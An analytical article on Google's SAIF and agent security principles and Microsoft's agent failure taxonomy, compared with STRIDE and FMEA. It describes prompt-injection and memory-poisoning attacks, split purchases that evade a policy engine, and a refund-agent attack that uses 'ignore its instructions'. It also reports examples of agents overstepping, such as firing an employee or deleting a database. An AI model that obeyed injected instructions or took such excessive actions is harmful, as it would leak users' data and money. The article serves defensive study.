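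By then Google had helped form the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops shared guidance and tools. Its founding sponsors included Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). In October 2024 CoSAI had 35 partners and three areas of work: the software supply chain, preparing defenders and managing AI risk. It later added a fourth, on secure design for agents. In September 2025 Google donated the data behind the Risk Map to CoSAI. Google and Microsoft therefore shared a forum on AI security before either published its agent guidance, although this alone doesn't show that either company influenced the other's guidance.

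Prompt injection is more serious in agents. In the Google Cloud paper *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone compare three hypothetical products that are all vulnerable to it. The first is an internal chatbot that helps new employees navigate company documents. The second is a public chatbot, which is riskier because anyone can attack it. The third is a customer service agent that can cancel orders and buy replacements. They rate it the riskiest because its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. A bug bar that rates flaws only by type would give all three products the same rating.

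It is hard to tell how much the Risk Map covered agents before 2025, because Google has revised its pages without dating the changes. The strongest evidence is the October 2024 announcement, which includes "generative AI-powered agents" among the questionnaire's topics but does not list the map's agent risks or controls.

Google's undated page *Risks* describes "rogue actions" as unintended actions by an agent, "whether accidental or malicious", and attributes the accidental ones to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. It suggests limiting the agent's permissions, giving users control over its actions and checking the model's output. The entry refers to the "projected ability" of advanced models to act with some autonomy, so it seems to have been written before agents were common.

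Google's *Controls* has three entries specifically for agents, covering permissions, user approval and observability (a record of what the agent did and why). Only observability is labeled "New," so the 2024 map probably already contained rogue actions, limited permissions and user approval, and Google probably added observability later, with its agent guidance. If so, human control and limited powers, two of the three principles that Google published in May 2025, were already in SAIF.

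The current entry on permissions has clearly changed since then. It suggests using "reference monitors", the term Anderson's panel used in 1972, to limit the personal information that an agent shares.

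## Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, April 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team created a taxonomy specifically for agents, which Google had covered in a few entries of a general map of AI risks. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, of which the team classified 16 as security failures and 11 as safety failures. Many of the security failures would look familiar to an engineer trained on STRIDE, but the taxonomy also draws on sources outside security, namely a method for analyzing breakdowns in machinery and Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI.

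### How the AI Red Team built the list

Bryan and colleagues interviewed people outside Microsoft who were building agents, then worked with groups inside the company, including its research division, security response center and Office of Responsible AI. They tried to make agents fail, reviewed code and threat models, and talked to researchers about designs still in development.

Microsoft's announcement gives the steps in a different order, starting with failures from the team's own attacks and ending with the outside interviews, which helped to "polish" the list. The order matters a little because observed failures are stronger evidence than interviews about possible ones. Bryan and colleagues do not report how many people they interviewed, how many systems they tested or which failures they had seen. In 2026 Microsoft described the first version as "largely forward-looking", so many of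 the entries were probably predictions.

Because agents vary so much, the team looked for failures in five abilities that most agents have at least some of: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents.

To illustrate these abilities, Bryan and colleagues drew a data flow diagram of a system that investigates security alerts. Its agents monitor the output of security tools, with separate agents for threat intelligence, affected machines and malware. They use a shared record of earlier incidents to connect related alerts, and they queue new incidents for human analysts. Unlike the email assistant in the earlier example, this system responds to events without waiting for a user's request.

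### Security and safety, novel and existing

Bryan and colleagues also sort the failures into novel ones, which occur only in agents, and existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more harmful in agents.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Agent compromise; agent injection; agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation; agent provisioning poisoning; multi-agent jailbreaks | Organizational knowledge loss; prioritization that endangers users; intra-agent responsible AI issues; harms of allocation between users |
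| Existing | XPIA; memory poisoning and theft; knowledge base poisoning; function compromise; human-in-the-loop bypass; resource exhaustion; incorrect permissions; excessive agency; insufficient isolation; loss of data provenance | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; user impersonation; insufficient transparency and accountability; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |

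Some of the safety failures have names that need explaining. In an "intra-agent responsible AI issue", one agent sends another harmful language, and a user sees it when reading the record of how the agents reached a decision. A harm of allocation occurs when an agent treats some users worse than others, for example by scheduling a global team's meetings for the convenience of its American members. Organizational knowledge loss can happen when a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to do it. A parasocial relationship is an unhealthy attachment to an agent. Bryan and colleagues describe a user who falls in love with an agent and suffers when an update resets its personality.

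"Novel" means new to generative AI, but some of the novel failures predate it. In one example of prioritization, an agent that adds entries to a database runs low on storage and deletes all the existing entries to make room. Microsoft's 2019 list included a similar failure, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. All six novel security failures concern systems with several agents. XPIA, which the team considered potentially the most significant failure of all, is in the existing category.

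The definitions of security and safety do not mention an attacker, but 14 of the 16 security examples involve one and none of the 11 safety examples do. As a result, 25 of the 27 failures are classified as they would have been under Microsoft's 2019 division into intentional and unintentional failures. The exceptions are excessive agency and loss of data provenance, the two security failures whose examples involve no attacker.

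### Failure mode and effects analysis

Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from reliability engineering. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* traces the method to a US military procedure from November 1949. NASA's Apollo program used it in the 1960s, and carmakers also adopted it. For each way a component can fail, engineers identify the possible causes, the effects and their severity, the means of detection and the existing safeguards.

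One of the Ministry of Defence's examples is a ship that fills its ballast tanks with seawater through an intake called a sea chest. If the intake gets blocked, the tanks do not fill and the ship becomes less stable. The crew would notice from the tank gauges or, in a severe case, from the ship's tilt. They could clear the blockage with steam or use one of three other intakes.

This approach suits a list that includes accidents as well as attacks, because a blocked intake has the same effect whether seaweed or a saboteur blocked it. But the traditional method, as set out in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), put damage from enemy weapons in a separate analysis and excluded software. Microsoft's red team therefore stretched the method considerably by applying it to software that can fail by accident or under attack.

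Bryan and colleagues also left out the 1980 standard's step of classifying each failure by severity, and they list specific effects only for the ten novel failures. This is understandable, since a misread instruction might waste a few minutes of one user's time and destroy another's whole database. A team that uses the taxonomy has to work out the severity and remaining effects for its own product.

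When that team ranks its failures, it can draw on Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a later guide to threat modeling. The guide advises setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. The extended form of FMEA combines severity with probability, but the guide warns against multiplying the two for products with huge numbers of users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

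The Ministry of Defence also warns that FMEA usually examines failures one at a time and can miss combinations of them. This is a serious limitation for agents, because attacks on them often combine several failures.

### Where the taxonomy came from

Bryan and colleagues write that they based their work on the team's experience with generative AI, the SDL and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. They do not mention STRIDE or Trustworthy Computing.

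The SDL indirectly connects the taxonomy to STRIDE. According to Microsoft's *Learn about security and privacy by design*, the SDL requires product teams to keep up-to-date threat models and data flow diagrams for all major parts of a service. The threat models of Microsoft's agents that the red team reviewed probably existed because of this rule. Bryan and colleagues' data flow diagram and their advice on trust boundaries come from the same tradition.

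Microsoft's earlier work on AI also links the taxonomy to STRIDE. Microsoft's announcement presents the taxonomy as a continuation of its 2019 list of machine learning failures, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is the first author of that list and the last author of the taxonomy. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, describe Microsoft's guidance from that period as based on STRIDE. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers developers to the company's 2019 guide. These links make STRIDE a documented but distant ancestor of the taxonomy. The SDL is the only documented link between the taxonomy and Trustworthy Computing.

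Microsoft may have started applying FMEA to AI through its Responsible AI Standard. The second version, released in June 2022, sets rules for how Microsoft's teams should build AI (Microsoft, 2022). One rule requires teams to define predictable failures and their effects on people, and the first recommendation under it is to conduct an FMEA. But Microsoft was already using the term "failure modes" for AI in 2019, so the standard may have confirmed an existing habit.

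### Comparing the security failures with STRIDE

The documented links do not show how much of STRIDE remains in the taxonomy. Bryan and colleagues never map the failures they list onto STRIDE's six threats. The table below maps shortened versions of Microsoft's examples onto those threats, but the mapping is not Microsoft's. The last column gives a judgment on whether the usual defense against each threat, such as access control against tampering, would stop the example.

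| Failure | Example | Closest STRIDE threat | Would the usual defense work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | A user's prompt makes an agent refuse everyone's later requests | Tampering | In part |
| Agent injection | An attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus | Tampering | Yes |
| Agent impersonation | A malicious agent takes the name of an existing one | Spoofing | Yes |
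| Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker changes the process that creates new agents, giving each one a backdoor | Tampering | Yes |
| Agent flow manipulation | A prompt makes an agent output a keyword that ends the job early | Tampering | In part |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | A prompt leads one agent to write text that makes the next agent ignore its rules | Elevation of privilege | In part |
| Memory poisoning | An attacker gets an agent to remember a harmful instruction | Tampering | In part |
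| Knowledge base poisoning | An employee adds praise to the records that an agent uses for performance reviews | Tampering | Yes |
| XPIA | A document makes an agent send private files to a stranger | Elevation of privilege | In part |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | An attacker floods a user with approval requests until the user approves a harmful one | Elevation of privilege | In part |
| Function compromise | An attacker alters a plugin so that it sends them documents | Tampering | Yes |
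| Incorrect permissions | An agent shows personnel data to a user who may not see it | Elevation of privilege | In part |
| Resource exhaustion | A prompt makes the system call one agent 100,000 times | Denial of service | Yes |
| Insufficient isolation | Code that an agent writes and runs reaches a company database | Elevation of privilege | Yes |
| Excessive agency | A manager asks for advice about an employee, and the agent fires the employee | None | No |
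| Loss of data provenance | Classified data loses its label, and an agent shows it to the wrong user | Information disclosure | Yes |

STRIDE fits eight of these 16 failures well. In those cases, ordinary software can enforce the defense without understanding what anyone wrote. It can verify an agent's identity, control who changes a plugin, limit the number of calls or keep labels attached to data. STRIDE fits half of the security failures Microsoft considers novel and half of the existing ones.

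Another seven fit STRIDE only in part, because the damage matches a STRIDE threat but the attacker succeeds by influencing a model or a person with permission to act. In the example of incorrect permissions, the agent has to read personnel data that users are not allowed to see and turn it into tasks for them, so it could not work under the usual remedy of giving it only the user's permissions. In the example of the approval requests, a stronger login would not help, because the user is allowed to approve the action.

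Excessive agency fits STRIDE worst. Nobody impersonated the manager or gained a new permission, and the agent already had access to every function of the personnel system. The closest match is the rogue administrator, which Kohnfelder and Garg described in 1999 but the STRIDE tables left out. Least privilege would help, since an agent that only gives advice does not need the power to fire people. But a team that asked only who might spoof, tamper or gain privileges could miss the problem.

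None of the 16 security failures is mainly about repudiation. Its counterpart is a safety failure, insufficient transparency and accountability. In the taxonomy's example, employees sue over their bonuses, and the company cannot explain how its agent set them because nobody kept a record. User impersonation, in which an agent passes for a human, resembles spoofing, but the taxonomy lists it as a safety failure rather than a security one.

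Other specialists have disagreed about how well STRIDE covers agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025), published the same month as Microsoft's taxonomy, lists nine threats and assigns each to at least one STRIDE category by reading the categories broadly. For example, it classifies overwhelming human reviewers with alerts as denial of service, and using an agent to talk someone into a harmful action as spoofing. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) argues that STRIDE does not capture such attacks well, and adds a seventh category for threats specific to agents, including prompt injection and unsafe tool use.

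A seventh category would cover the cases that only partly fit the original six, but teams would still have to work out how to defend against them. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested their system on a total of about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. Their results cannot show whether people using the original six categories would have missed anything.

STRIDE works better when a team applies it only to the ordinary software that runs an agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied it at the boundaries where this software turns input it does not control into something privileged. Four of STRIDE's six categories produced concrete weaknesses to look for in the code.

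### Poisoning an assistant's memory

The taxonomy includes one experiment, led by Giorgio Severi, on an email assistant much like the one in the earlier example. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could reply to a message, ignore it or notify the user. It also had a long-term memory and decided for itself what to store there and when to consult it.

Before the test, the researchers sent the assistant a message that looked like ordinary business mail but contained a harmful instruction. The assistant stored the instruction as if it were a useful fact. If it later recalled the instruction while answering mail about the company's internal code, it would forward those messages to an outsider.

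The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails. Ten called for a reply, and all ten concerned internal code. The attack succeeded on four of the ten. In the other six, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying and to save relevant new information. It then checked every time, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

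With only ten emails, four successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. The explanation is more convincing than the exact figures, because in the first round the attack worked every time the assistant consulted its memory. A developer might reasonably make the same change that made the assistant more dangerous, because an assistant is more useful when it remembers its user's projects. The poisoned memory had no noticeable effect on how the assistant handled unrelated mail, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

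An ordinary threat model could easily miss this attack. A team that checked the memory for tampering would find that only the assistant can write to it, but the assistant wrote what a stranger had told it to write. The attack also combined prompt injection, memory poisoning and a legitimate permission to send mail, so an FMEA that examined each of these separately could underestimate the danger.

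Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval for anything the assistant stores, and checking that a memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Either measure could have stopped this attack. But requiring approval for every memory would give the user many more requests to read, and the taxonomy already includes attacks that exploit tired users. Checking relevance automatically would probably require another model, which an attacker might also fool.

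### Recommended defenses

Much of the other advice is conventional. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can set its permissions separately and trace its actions. They also recommend isolating agents from systems they do not need and keeping logs that help a team notice failures in time to respond.

Bryan and colleagues also want ordinary software to control parts of an agent's work, for example by limiting which tools the agent can use in certain circumstances. An email assistant might lose the ability to send attachments after it reads a message from a stranger. They acknowledge that such limits reduce the autonomy that makes agents valuable, and they leave each developer to decide how to balance the two.

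Microsoft is cautious about human approval. Software has a poor record of obtaining meaningful consent, and the taxonomy cites cookie banners and attacks that send someone repeated login requests until the person accepts one. Approval can also fail without an attacker. In one of the safety failures the taxonomy describes, an agent asks for permission to send an email but does not say who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and the agent sends a sensitive document to people who should not have it.

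In its announcement, Microsoft promises suggested defenses for each category of harm, but the paper groups them by type of defense, so a team has to work out which ones apply to which failure. For some failures, such as a user's romantic attachment to an agent, few of the defenses apply.

### Misalignment as an effect

Bryan and colleagues list misalignment as one of eight effects that failures can have, not as one of the 27 failures. They define a misaligned agent as one that acts "to pursue an intent and purpose not desired by the user or creator." They distinguish this from action abuse, in which the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves an attacker. The poisoned email assistant is an example of action abuse, because it kept answering its user's mail.

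Treating misalignment as an effect makes some sense in an FMEA. An agent might pursue the wrong goal because of bad training data, a flawed model or an attack, and engineers have to find the cause before they can fix it. Bryan and colleagues explicitly include causes that involve no attacker.

The individual entries do not reflect this. The taxonomy lists misalignment as an effect of all six novel security failures, each of which involves an attacker, but of none of the four novel safety failures. The agent that emptied its database to make room for new entries pursued its goal in a way nobody wanted, but the only effects listed are harm to users and loss of their trust. The same is true of a laboratory agent that goes ahead with an experiment that produces a dangerous substance while people are in the room.

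The taxonomy's scope may explain why it omits models that pursue the wrong goal without an attacker's involvement. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless being part of an agent adds something new. But they include hallucinations, which also come from the model, because a false statement does more damage when an agent acts on it. The same argument would apply to a model that pursues the wrong goal. A team working through the 27 entries would look for attackers who might redirect its agent, but could easily overlook an agent that goes wrong without one. When Microsoft added "goal hijacking" in 2026, it again described the work of an attacker.

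### Excessive agency as a security failure

The agent that fired an employee and the agent that emptied its database each had a legitimate task and too much power, and each chose a harmful way to carry out the task. Bryan and colleagues nevertheless classify the firing, a case of excessive agency, as an existing security failure and the database case as a novel safety failure.

The taxonomy's definition of security does not clearly explain the difference, because either act could count as a loss of integrity. The likely remedy may explain the difference better, since security engineers manage permissions and restricting the first agent's access would solve most of the problem. But the database agent would also have been harmless without permission to delete.

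Because of this classification, a company with separate departments for security and safety failures might assign these two agents to different people, although both agents need tighter permissions. If the security department only looked for attackers, it might dismiss the personnel agent as a malfunction.

### Social harms and the Responsible AI Standard

Most of the social harms in the taxonomy came from Microsoft's responsible AI work, which was separate from its security tradition. The company's Responsible AI Standard breaks broad principles such as accountability into concrete goals, with required steps for each (Microsoft, 2022). One of its 17 goals covers security, in a single sentence requiring teams to follow the company's security policy, so Microsoft already had separate rules for security and responsible AI before the red team sorted agent failures.

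Bryan and colleagues write that the standard informed what they counted as responsible AI. They cite it directly for harms of allocation, and several other safety failures closely match its goals:

| Safety failure | Closest goal in the standard |
|---|---|
| User impersonation | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Support informed human oversight and control |
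| Harms of allocation | Provide similar quality of service to different groups |
| Bias amplification | Minimize stereotyping and demeaning output |
| Misinterpretation of instructions, hallucinations | Plan for predictable failures |

The standard has no close match for parasocial relationships, in which users become emotionally attached to an AI system, or for organizational knowledge loss, in which a company forgets how to do work such as its own accounting. It does require teams to make the people who oversee an AI system aware that they may rely on it too heavily, but for overreliance Bryan and colleagues cite a list of AI security risks instead.

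The standard also lets the taxonomy cover accidents, which the SDL's bug bar did not. It requires teams to prevent predictable failures by design where possible, provide a fallback where not, and train the people who oversee the system. Teams must also plan for failures they did not predict, including how long it would take to return to an earlier version of the system. But Microsoft wrote these rules in 2022, before agents were common, and returning to an earlier version of an agent would not undo actions it had already taken, such as deleting a database.

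## Google's three agent security principles, May 2025 to 2026

A month after Microsoft's red team listed 27 ways for agents to fail, Díaz and colleagues at Google named two risks and organized their advice around three principles and two layers of defense. They start by going through the parts of a simplified agent, with questions for developers to ask about their own designs.

| Part | What it does | Main security problem |
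|---|---|---|
| Application and perception | Collects the user's requests and other input, such as emails or sensor readings | Telling the user's commands apart from everything else |
| Reasoning core | Combines the input with the developer's instructions and makes a plan | Mistakes and injected instructions can build up over several rounds |
| Tools | Carry out the plan | A bad plan now does real damage, and a third-party tool may come with a deceptive description |
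| Memory | Keeps facts and preferences between tasks | A planted instruction can affect later tasks, and one user's data can reach another |
| Rendering | Formats the answer for display | Unsafe output can run code in a browser or leak data |

One question is whether the agent ever acts when its user is away. The email assistant from the earlier example works on request, so someone is there to approve its actions. When an agent responds to events on its own, like Microsoft's system for investigating security alerts, there may be nobody to approve what it does.

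### Rogue actions and data disclosure

The first risk is rogue actions, which can be accidental or caused by prompt injection. For example, an agent might misread a button on a complicated website and buy something by mistake.

The second risk is sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information. It overlaps with the first, since an assistant that forwards a contract to a stranger has done both. Listing disclosure separately is still useful because data can leak through steps that look harmless. An attacker might get the agent to visit a web address that contains the data, or to hide a password in the note that programmers attach to a code change.

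Neither risk clearly covers an agent that stops working. Microsoft's taxonomy includes resource exhaustion, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists denial of service separately, but Díaz and colleagues concentrate on agents that do too much.

### Human controllers

The first principle is that every agent must have a defined set of people who control it. The system must distinguish their instructions from all other input and should get their explicit confirmation before taking a critical or irreversible action, such as making a large payment or changing security settings. An agent that works for a team needs its own identity and clear rules about who may do what, so that one member cannot use it to access another's data.

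Díaz and colleagues want companies to adapt their existing infrastructure for "Authentication, Authorization, and Auditing." Authentication establishes who someone is, authorization determines what they may do, and auditing records what they did. The three principles correspond roughly to these functions, which shows that Díaz and colleagues were extending ordinary access control, though they don't draw the parallel and mention the infrastructure only under the second principle.

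Authentication only partly satisfies the first principle, because a login shows who started a session but not who is behind each instruction. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, objected to this part of Google's paper. He quoted its question about whether an agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted input and answered that no agent can. He thought the wording "implies a solution that does not exist", though he noted that Díaz and colleagues concede the point soon afterward.

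Ordinary software can meet the requirement until the model reads the prompt, because the email application can distinguish text the user typed from text that arrived by email. After the model reads the prompt, a cautious developer has to treat the agent as suspect.

Google is inconsistent about how often an agent should ask for confirmation. The paper limits confirmation to critical or irreversible actions, but in its SAIF controls Google asks for user approval of "any actions" that alter the user's data or act on the user's behalf. An email assistant that followed the SAIF wording would have to ask before every reply. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025), an industry group that Google helped form, warned in its own principles for agents that relying too much on human intervention leads to "control fatigue" and can turn a safeguard into security theater. The paper's narrower rule is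 better, for the same reason that Microsoft was cautious about approval requests.

### Limited powers

The second principle adapts least privilege to agents. Administrators have usually given a program a fixed set of permissions, but a general-purpose agent does many different jobs, so Díaz and colleagues want its permissions to change with each task. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, should not be able to delete files. In a way this returns to the original rule, since Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 about the privileges necessary "to complete the job."

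Chuvakin (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Google Cloud's newsletter for security executives, that security leaders are often surprised at how much a "traditional 1980s-style security control" does for AI agents.

If a user asked the email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, it would get permission to read mail and nothing else. If the user also asked it to send the summary to Mike, it would get permission to send mail, but only to Mike.

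Something has to decide which permissions each task needs. Willison could only imagine using more AI for this, which seemed risky to him because a prompt injection could influence that decision too. Google's *Focus on Agents*, the SAIF page on agents, offers a partial answer by saying that permissions should adapt to the user's query and to "trusted contextual information." If the system sets the permissions before the agent opens any email, an email cannot change them. But this does not work when the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", because the right permissions then depend on what the email says.

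The principle also requires that agents cannot raise their own privileges and that users can inspect and revoke what they have delegated. Díaz and colleagues suggest doing this with credentials such as OAuth tokens, which give an application limited access to an account without the account's password.

Google Cloud later gave more specific advice about whose authority an agent should use. Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, distinguish an agent that uses its own identity from one that passes the user's identity to each tool. The first suits an agent whose users all have the same permissions. If their permissions differ, the tool has to identify which user made the request. Kohnfelder and Garg expected the same of servers in their 1999 memo. Passing on the user's identity would stop an employee from using a shared agent to read someone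 else's personnel file, but the email assistant could still forward the contract, because its user is allowed to forward it.

### Observable actions and planning

The third principle extends audit logging, the usual defense against repudiation in STRIDE. Díaz and colleagues want a record of an agent's inputs, the tools it used, the details it passed to them, its outputs and, ideally, the steps in its reasoning. The record needs protection because it will contain private data.

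Recording the inputs and reasoning matters more for agents than for most software. A mail server's log would show that the contract went out from the user's account, as if the user had sent it. A fuller log would not prevent the theft, but it would show that the assistant had read a stranger's message just before, so an investigator would know to examine that message.

This principle also requires developers to label each action, for example by whether it only reads data or also changes it. Chuvakin calls these labels "action manifests." Automated defenses need the labels in order to judge an action before it happens.

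Observability was probably the only one of the three principles that SAIF did not already contain. The observability control has a "new" label, and an older, undated version of the rogue actions entry suggests only permissions, user control and checks on the model's output. Willison had doubts about parts of the other two principles but wrote that he loved this one.

### The policy engine

The first of Google's two layers of defense is a policy engine outside the model, which Díaz and colleagues illustrate with a spending rule for a shopping agent. The engine allows purchases under $100, asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500, and blocks anything above $500, even if the user asked for it.

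This rule is easy to evade if the engine looks at each purchase separately. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to buy $800 worth of gift cards in ten purchases of $80. Every purchase is below $100, so the engine allows all ten without asking anyone. Díaz and colleagues write that an engine can also consider the agent's previous actions. One way to do that would be to apply the same limits to the day's total:

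| Purchase | Day's total if it goes through | Rule applied to each purchase | Rule applied to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $80 | Allow | Allow |
| Second to sixth | $160 to $480 | Allow | Ask the user |
| Seventh | $560 | Allow | Block |

The attacker now gets $80 without the user's approval, and at most $480 if the user approves every request. The same limit would stop an agent that misread a checkout page and kept ordering the same item. But a user who had already spent $450 on legitimate purchases could not buy the headphones that day, and an attacker could take $80 a day without triggering an approval request.

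Díaz and colleagues also suggest that after an agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, the engine should block it from sending email outside the company unless the user approves. This might not save the contract, because nobody may know that the stranger is suspicious. A developer could treat every outside sender as suspicious, but an assistant that reads an inbox would then need approval for most of the email it sends outside the company. Willison praised the engine because it requires approval only for risky actions, so users are less likely to click "yes" to everything. That advantage depends on how precisely the rules can identify risky actions.

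In Anderson's terms, the policy engine is a reference monitor for an agent's actions. His requirement that every access go through the monitor is easiest to meet when the agent uses named tools such as "send email" or "purchase item." In Chuvakin's example, an attacker tricks a cloud agent into trying to delete all databases, and the engine recognizes the action from its manifest and blocks it. An agent that uses a web browser is harder to check because a click can open a picture on one page and complete a purchase on another, so no manifest can describe a click's effect in advance.

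Google has since turned part of this idea into a product. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes an Agent Gateway that can enforce a company's policies on all connections between its agents and their tools or other agents. The gateway comes closer to Anderson's requirement, provided the company sends all of its agents' traffic through it.

### Defenses that use AI models

Rules also handle context poorly. If an agent reads a document and then sends an email, the email may be what the user wanted or it may be theft, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two. The second layer therefore uses AI models to look for danger, and Díaz and colleagues describe three techniques.

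In adversarial training, developers train the agent's model on many examples of attacks to ignore or report hidden instructions. They often mark the parts of each prompt so that the model can learn to treat them differently.

Guard models are separate, usually smaller models that check the agent's inputs or outputs. A guard model might flag text in an email that reads like a command, even if the text contains none of the phrases a simple filter would match.

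A model can also analyze the agent's plan before the agent acts and estimate how likely the plan is to lead to a bad outcome. If the estimate is high, a person could review the plan or the policy engine could apply stricter rules.

None of these techniques offers a guarantee. Díaz and colleagues write that new attacks can still fool the models, which may also fail in unpredictable ways. They consider this layer inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions. The policy engine is also inadequate on its own, because nobody can write rules for every action in every situation that stop attacks without blocking useful work.

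Willison wrote that he had trouble seeing why defenses without guarantees were worth adding. The best argument for them involves actions that the rules have to allow. If a user wants the assistant to email document summaries to clients, the policy engine must let it send mail. A guard model that catches most hidden instructions would then reduce the number of successful attacks. This benefit may not last, because attackers can keep rewriting a message until it gets past the guard model. An agent's own mistakes do not adapt in this way, so guard models may be more dependable against them than against attackers.

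Google recommends testing both layers continually. Developers should check that old fixes still work, try variations on known attacks, and use red teams and outside researchers to find new ones.

### An unlabeled threat model

Adam Shostack reviewed the paper in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He wrote that the paper has the main components of a threat model, although Google does not call it one. The paper fits the four steps he described at Microsoft in 2008. Its diagram of the agent shows the system, the two risks are what can go wrong, the principles and layers are what to do about it, and the testing is the final check.

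Shostack considers it a template that a team building a particular agent could fill in with more specific threats and defenses. He also thinks it helps customers. He and Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the 1999 STRIDE memo, have been urging companies to publish their threat models so that buyers can judge a product's security and work out which defenses they still have to add.

He joked that the need to limit an agent's powers was hardly news, but conceded that it was worth writing down. He compared Google's paper with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, where he thought nobody had stated this principle. He found that MCP lacked strong authentication and authorization, so developers had to add their own, and he expected many to do it badly.

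One of Shostack's criticisms concerns the word "alignment," which Díaz and colleagues use to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match the user's intent. He asked whose interests an agent would serve if the travel company Expedia used Google's Gemini model to sell him a ticket. He also pointed out that Google's AI research division, DeepMind, has elsewhere defined alignment by human values and society's goals, and misalignment by the developer's intent.

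Google's later *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a list of seven questions for security staff, makes clear whose intent Google means by defining a rogue action as one "not aligned with the user's intent." But the policy engine blocks the $800 laptop purchase even when the user wants it, so it must also enforce someone else's intent, such as that of the company that deployed the agent. The May 2025 definition covers this case better because it includes actions that violate a policy.

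### Who has to do the work

Shostack also wanted Google to be clearer about "who has to do what." He thought most of the paragraph on testing described work for Google's customers, but it ends by mentioning Google's own reward program for outside researchers, so a customer could read the whole paragraph as describing what Google already does.

Google's SAIF is more definite and assigns all three agent controls to "Model Consumers," the companies that use AI models to build products. "Model Creators," who train the models, share responsibility for adversarial training and input filtering. In Shostack's example, Expedia would have to limit the ticket agent's permissions, get the traveler's approval and keep the records, while Google would help make Gemini harder to fool. When Google builds an agent on its own model, it has both roles.

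Google sells a platform for running agents and offers a free toolkit for writing them, the Agent Development Kit. Neither fits well under the two roles of creating or consuming a model, so Curry and Beanish divide each SAIF control into what Google Cloud does and what the customer should consider. For observability, the platform sends basic measurements automatically, and customers can turn on more detailed logs. For user approval, Curry and Beanish give the application developer primary responsibility.

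CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides the work among eight roles instead of two. It gives providers of agent platforms and toolkits primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's use of tools, and application developers a supporting role. CoSAI also argues in *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) that as agents become more autonomous, responsibility shifts from their users to the developers and platform providers.

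CoSAI's division of responsibility is closer to the view of Kern, who co-wrote the paper, that platforms should protect developers from their own mistakes. Under SAIF, each product's developer is responsible for putting the agent controls in place. This makes some sense, because only a shop knows whether a $300 purchase is routine. But the developer could set the spending limit and the platform could enforce it, so that developers would not have to build a policy engine for every product.

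### SAIF 2.0

Google announced SAIF 2.0, an expanded version of SAIF, on October 6, 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) lists three new elements: a risk map for agents, the donation of SAIF's risk data to CoSAI, and security features that Google was adding to its own agents to apply the three principles. The third would be the most interesting, because Google had called its approach "aspirational" in May, but Kotsovinos and Flynn do not specify the features or the agents.

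The risk map repeats much of the May paper, including the parts of an agent and the two risks, and adds some attacks that the paper did not describe. Google warns that an attacker can take over the communication between two agents even if each one is secure by itself. Attackers can also target guard models, since these have weaknesses of their own.

Another addition is the delayed attack. In Google's example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden instruction to open the user's front door whenever the user says a certain unrelated word. A policy engine that only checks whether the agent has recently read anything suspicious could miss this attack, because the invitation may have arrived weeks earlier. To catch it, the system would have to record where each stored instruction came from. In April, Microsoft's red team had similarly advised developers to put trust boundaries inside an agent's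 memory.

On the same day, Google started a separate reward program for people who report flaws in its AI products. The program excluded complaints about harmful content. Google asked users to send those through the product's feedback form so that its AI safety teams could see the context. Google therefore also separates some safety problems from security, even though its definition of rogue actions includes accidents.

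Three months later, Google Cloud again compared prompt injection to SQL injection. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, called it "the new SQL injection" because attackers can use it so easily. They recommended a filter that inspects every input and output, but also strongly advised against giving agents accounts with broad access.

### The refund agent

On August 17, 2026, Google published a working example of these defenses. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer service agent that handles returns. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short program to calculate any restocking deduction, and records the refund in a database. In the example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, and print the server's settings, which may include secret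 keys.

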